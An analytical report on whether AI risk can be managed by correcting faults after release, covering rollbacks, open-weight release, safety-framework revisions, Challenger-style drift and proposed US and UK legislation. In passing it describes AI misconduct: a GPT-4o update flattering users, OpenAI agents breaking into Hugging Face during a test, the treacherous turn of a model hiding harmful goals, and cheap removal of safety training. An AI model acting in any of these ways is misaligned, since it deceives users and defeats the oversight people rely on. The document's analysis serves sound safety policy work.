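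The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many tasks they work for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would make such decisions faster, but somebody still has to decide which score requires withdrawal, and a developer has an interest in setting that threshold high.

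### Evidence that these processes reduce harm

The GPT-4o withdrawal is good evidence that monitoring and rollback can shorten people's exposure to a fault. OpenAI didn't measure how much harm the update caused, so nobody can say how much harm the withdrawal prevented. Mozilla's repairs are a concrete benefit of giving defenders early access, although it is uncertain how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have used. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws found in the project had been patched, and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic withheld them because attackers could use them before patches are widely installed.

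Much of the evidence about company policies concerns procedure. METR's comparison records what companies have promised to do. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes calls for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company kept its main commitments, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass by completing every assessment on time, even if the assessments missed the most important fault. OpenAI carried out its usual evaluations, expert testing and A/B test before releasing the flattering update, and still made the wrong decision.

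The payment company could collect better evidence by recording when each fault began, when staff detected it, when they restricted the agent, when they repaired the fault, and how many customers it harmed. Comparing one fault under the old monitoring with one under the new would prove little, because chance could easily explain the difference between ten harms and six. If four faults caused 40 harms under the old monitoring and four caused 24 under the new, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. That comparison would take two years at one fault per version and four versions a year, and it would be fair only if the faults were about equally dangerous.

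## Whether a continuing process is enough

Better records would show whether the payment company corrects faults faster than it used to. They wouldn't show whether correcting faults after release is a sensible way to manage the risk in the first place. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Nobody can foresee every failure.
2. Use reveals failures that tests miss.
3. The early failures are bearable.
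4. People correct faults faster than the harm grows.
5. Organisations act on what they learn.

There is good evidence that tests miss failures and that use reveals some of them. OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but the problem became clear within days. Most of the disagreement is about whether the early failures are tolerable, whether they are corrected fast enough, and whether organisations learn from them.

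### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against "trial without error", his name for a rule that nobody may try anything new without first showing that it will do no harm. Such a rule blocks gains in safety along with the dangers, because the same drug or machine often brings both, and people can't separate them without trying it.

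Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, or preventing predicted dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted. Suppose the payment company can think of 100 serious failures and afford to prevent ten. If only three of the 100 will happen and the company can't tell which, it will prevent 0.3 of them on average. Spending the same money on fast refunds and a reliable off switch would help with all three, and also with failures it never thought of. Wildavsky still favoured anticipation for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent.

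Adam Thierer applied similar reasoning to digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that the law should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they appear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They want governments to invest in resilience, and they oppose trying to keep the technology in a few hands.

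OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. In 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for months because it feared misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it had expected at the time that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, which would justify great caution even with weak systems. It now expects a series of steadily more capable systems, so it thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. That works only if each system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to apply. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and that it would then change its plans for continuous deployment.

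### Harm that leaves no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for disasters that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors."

A good record offers little comfort here. Suppose each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, and developers released four generations a year. The chance of surviving ten years would be:

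0.99^40 ≈ 67%

Nobody would be left to learn from a disaster, so anyone looking back on 40 releases would see a record without one. By the rule of three, that record would rule out only a risk above about 7% per release.

Most irreversible harm is far less extreme. The payment company may be unable to recall a wrong payment, but it can compensate the customer and repair the agent. Whether a failure is bearable depends on whom it affects. If a raid bankrupts the company, other companies can learn from it, but its managers and any customers who lost their savings do not get another try.

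Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply Bostrom's point to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose the goals a model acquires in training, and can test their methods of control only on models too weak to overpower people. The first model strong enough to do so will also be the first real test of those methods, and if they fail, no one will be able to repair the model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a model to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

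### Whether smaller failures give warning

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book does little to establish. If progress is gradual, weaker models should fail first in ways people survive, and developers can learn from those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first model able to win against humans. But the smaller the step to that model from the last one people could control, the more developers could learn about it from the earlier model's failures.

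Other industries have learned from failures. According to Behrens and Özcan, the United States introduced its first safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. A dam failure can flood only the land downstream, so engineers elsewhere could apply what was learned from it.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest AI example so far. It did real damage but killed nobody, and OpenAI has promised to change its monitoring. On 23 July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill in the House of Representatives that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In Britain, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Neither the bill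 nor the letter is itself a safeguard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that by mid-September the US Senate had three rival AI proposals and no timetable for voting on any of them.

The number of warnings people need makes a large difference. Suppose one failure in 100 of a certain kind is catastrophic, and the rest are minor. If developers remove the cause after the first failure, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. If they act only after the tenth, it is:

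1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

Minor failures also have to share a cause with a catastrophe to warn of it. Engineers learn little about deception from a model that misreads an invoice and sends a payment twice. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described a worse possibility, the treacherous turn. A model with harmful goals that understands it is too weak to achieve them has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough, so there would be few warnings or none.

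For that to happen, every earlier model with bad goals would have to hide them well. Developers train many models, and a clumsy one should act too early and get caught. OpenAI's agents, for example, caused an outage and set off an alert before they reached Hugging Face. But developers who catch clumsy models still don't know how many skilful ones they missed. Smaller failures are likely enough to justify watching for them closely, but their absence is weak evidence of safety.

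### Model weights that nobody can recall

The clearest example of an irreversible step in AI today is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. About a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already made copies.

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they are public. They can't ban a user, force anyone to install a fix or switch the model off. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Developers can still learn from failures, but they can apply the lessons only to their next model, and the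 faulty one stays in use.

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent misuse either. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. But the attempts leave records on the company's servers, so the company can suspend the account and strengthen the safeguard, whereas nobody monitors a model that runs on an attacker's own computer.

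Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to anyone. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended that the government monitor open models and be ready to act, but not restrict them yet. That made sense if the models then available added little danger. But if monitoring reveals a danger, the government can restrict only models that developers haven't yet published. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should develop safer open models itself, because China already makes most of the capable ones and would otherwise dominate the field.

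Open models trail closed ones. Hedlin cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking in July 2026. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous new skill, defenders have roughly that long before anybody can download a model with a similar one. That may be too short, judging by the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing.

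*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release", and another is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee was right to separate them, because a halt order can stop a service on a company's servers but does nothing about copies of a model on thousands of private computers. Any safeguard for published weights therefore has to come before publication.

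The committee also points out that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could regulate what developers sell in the country, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from publishing model weights online. That helps explain why the committee wants an international convention as well as domestic law. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

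Publishing a model adds the most danger when it can do something harmful that no public model can. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another one achieves little. A developer deciding whether to publish should compare its model with what is already public. However, several developers could each use a rival's recent release to justify releasing a slightly more capable model.

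### Whether correction can keep up

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects any technology people try to correct as they go. While the technology is new, they can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of cars. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

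In the agent's first month, the payment company can switch it off and hand its tasks back to the clerks. Three years later the clerks have gone, nobody remembers the old procedure, and customers expect payment within a minute. A manager can still switch the agent off, but doing so will stop wages and rent as well as wrong payments.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that stay easy to change and whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and at little expense, rather than rely on better prediction. His advice supports trial and error, provided somebody pays to keep decisions reversible. The payment company, for example, could keep enough trained clerks to handle urgent payments for a week. This will look like waste in every month the agent works, so the company should decide on it before the clerks leave.

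As use of the agent grows, each fault harms more people before the company corrects it, even if the company works as quickly as before. If use doubles every six months and each fault still takes 45 days to correct, the same kind of fault will harm four times as many people after a year. To keep the harm constant, the company would have to correct each fault in about 11 days.

AI is also changing quickly. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The institute is "highly uncertain" but believes that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes these passages in a transcript of a parliamentary hearing. The Straits Times'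 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the institute finds "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is the expert judgement of people who test these models, but it doesn't measure how fast correction works.

On harm, Burnham added that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase could come from better recognition of such attacks or more willingness to report them. Even so, it casts some doubt on the view that slow adoption will give society time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals and banks take years to change how they work. But criminal gangs can adopt new tools without a formal purchasing process, and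 a developer can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers to adopt it.

AI can also speed up repairs, as Mozilla's work on Firefox suggests, but some failures do their damage before any repair could begin. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026 that harms from AI may happen "at a huge scale and very quickly". If the overnight raid on the payment company takes six hours, correcting the agent will come too late whether staff need 15 days or 45. Only safeguards already in place, such as a cap on total payments per hour, can limit the loss.

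### When damage comes to seem normal

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber rings should have formed a seal. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that the rings sometimes came back damaged.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster rockets. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. When engineers first found erosion, in 1981, they investigated, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. They judged later and sometimes worse damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation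 of deviance.

She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. The schedule put pressure on them, but they largely followed the rules, reviewing each problem and recording a decision. Because NASA had a continuing process, her account is more troubling than the popular one for anyone who relies on such a process.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the discussion of temperature had considered only flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool conditions. Adding the flights without damage reveals a pattern:

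| Temperature of the rings at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far lower than on any of those four flights. The engineers had incident reports but hadn't compared them with the record of all flights, including those without damage.

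The payment company could drift in a similar way. Suppose it reviews the agent whenever there are more than ten near misses in a month. One month there are 12, no customer loses money, and the managers raise the limit by a quarter to avoid needless reviews. After six such increases, the limit is 38. Each increase looks small compared with the previous limit, and the absence of losses seems to justify it. To avoid this, the company could compare every proposed limit with the original one and have someone with no stake in the release schedule approve the change.

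OpenAI's decision to continue testing despite the warnings before the Hugging Face breach partly fits Vaughan's account. But the known warnings span only a few months, and pressure to finish the tests could explain the decision just as well.

In October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). People who resign are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and those who stayed may have good reasons for disagreeing with them. But when the most worried people leave, the company loses those most likely to object when it changes a limit.

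### Whether companies have loosened their commitments

Developers state in their safety frameworks what they will do if their models become too dangerous. Some revisions to the frameworks have weakened those promises, and others have added to them.

| | Earlier version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if the required safeguards are not ready | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone; published safety goals and regular risk reports |
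| OpenAI | 2023: persuasion is one of four tracked risks | April 2025: persuasion leaves the framework; OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | September 2025: adds a threshold for harmful manipulation and extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use |

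Anthropic's change is the most important because it removed a fixed stopping point. The company had already narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before first applying it to a model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that the company would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

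Anthropic's reasons were that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. It also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on.

Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from 5% to 4%. But if its customers and researchers then move to a rival, and that rival's risk doubles, the total returns to 5%. The argument that stopping alone would not lower the risk is sound in this case, but all five developers can make it, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

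Critics answer that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put a developer at a disadvantage, which is when competitors are pressing ahead. A fixed threshold, however crude, was meant to set off an alarm at a definite point. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told *Time* he was worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

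OpenAI's clause is narrower. The company would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. But a competitor's reckless actions would still trigger the clause, even though they don't make OpenAI's model any safer.

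Developers who learn from experience will sometimes revise their frameworks, but their reasons for loosening a rule matter. New evidence may show less danger, or the rule may have become burdensome or hard to apply. Anthropic's stated reasons are mostly of the second kind, as was NASA's reluctance to ground the shuttle over damaged O-rings. Unlike NASA, Anthropic announced and explained its change, so outsiders could object.

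Publishing risk reports instead of promising to stop also works only if outsiders can read the reports and act on them. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had security reasons, but the redactions make publishing a weaker substitute for a promise to stop. Outside checks are meanwhile increasing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

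Some developers want rules that would also bind their competitors. Burnham said that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and argued that Congress should require independent monitors at every company, because voluntary promises cover only the companies that make them.

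### One-off certification and approval before release

Certifying a product once makes sense if the product stays the same, people use it in predictable ways, and tests reproduce the main dangers, as is nearly true of a bicycle helmet. A general-purpose AI agent meets none of these conditions, and a certificate for last month's version could mislead customers about this month's version.

Requiring approval before release gives the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them. They think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The rival FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive, but it would also let the government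 block dangerous models.

Approval suits cases where a failure would be severe, the regulator can judge the evidence, and a delay would do relatively little harm. But the regulator would have the same short records and uncertain forecasts as the developer. It would also be biased toward delay, because the public will blame it for approving a harmful model but will rarely notice the harm that a delayed model could have prevented. Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error" is strongest here.

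The timing of approval also matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late. Hashim and colleagues also cover the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If a developer releases several models in two months, a regulator that needs three months for each review will either delay them all or approve most of them with little scrutiny. The regulator could instead require a full review only when a model gains a dangerous ability or a new power.

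*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the US government's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models made by US companies. This appears to be the wrong priority, because nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. The exemption might help American developers compete with Chinese ones, but only a review before publication could prevent harm from the weights themselves.

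### Bans

A ban is the best choice when a failure could be catastrophic and permanent, no safeguard is known to work, and no test short of real use could show that the system is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligent AI meets those conditions and call for an international treaty to stop its development. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American ban. People who expect gradual progress and useful warnings will think the conditions don't hold yet.

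A ban also has to define clearly what it prohibits. The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that Sanders's bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A vague ban might stop useful systems while developers argue about whether it covers the dangerous one. A national ban also leaves foreign developers free to continue, and they may be less careful. These objections are weaker against a narrow ban on something a regulator can check, such as giving an AI agent sole control of a bank's payment system.

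### Stopping points before irreversible steps

A continuing process can also include fixed stopping points. The developer learns from use while its mistakes can still be corrected, but may not take an irreversible step until it has met conditions set in advance. Behrens and Özcan describe something similar in nuclear power, where operators need a licence to build, run or dismantle a plant, and regulators inspect the plant between these stages.

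The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution, using the example of developing wild land. Waiting has a value of its own if people may learn something in the meantime. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits of $20 million a month. There is a 5% chance that the model has an ability criminals would use to cause $2 billion of damage. Three months of closed testing would reveal the ability 80% of the time, and the developer could then remove it. The expected costs are:

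publish now: 0.05 × $2,000 million = $100 million

wait three months: 3 × $20 million + 0.05 × 0.2 × $2,000 million = $80 million

Waiting is cheaper. Now suppose the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service, which it can withdraw if it discovers the problem after three months. If a tenth of the damage would happen by then, the expected cost is:

offer the service now: 0.05 × (0.8 × $200 million + 0.2 × $2,000 million) = $28 million

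So the same danger justifies waiting to publish the weights but not waiting to offer the service, if we ignore any loss from interrupting the service for repairs. The answer depends on the estimates. If the chance of the dangerous ability were below 3.75%, publishing immediately would have a smaller expected loss than waiting, and nobody is likely to know that chance so precisely.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stopping point of this kind, where developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. The International Center for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe* suggests stricter conditions for more capable models, perhaps limiting access to verified users. Verified access, as an intermediate stage, would produce some evidence from use, but each extra person with a copy makes a leak more likely.

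Sensible stopping points for the payment company would come before it lets the agent make instant payments to strangers, lifts the hourly cap on total payments, or dismisses the last trained clerks. At each one, the company should know what evidence it needs, who decides, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. By default it should wait, because the company can still take the step next month but can't undo it once taken.

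This approach suits systems whose early failures are bearable and whose irreversible steps are easy to recognise. It gives little protection if the developer can move the stopping points whenever a competitor gets ahead, so somebody outside the company needs the authority to refuse the most dangerous steps. It also misses dependence that builds up without any decision, such as when a bank becomes unable to work without its agent. The payment company could check for this by switching the agent off for a day every few months and seeing whether the clerks can cope.
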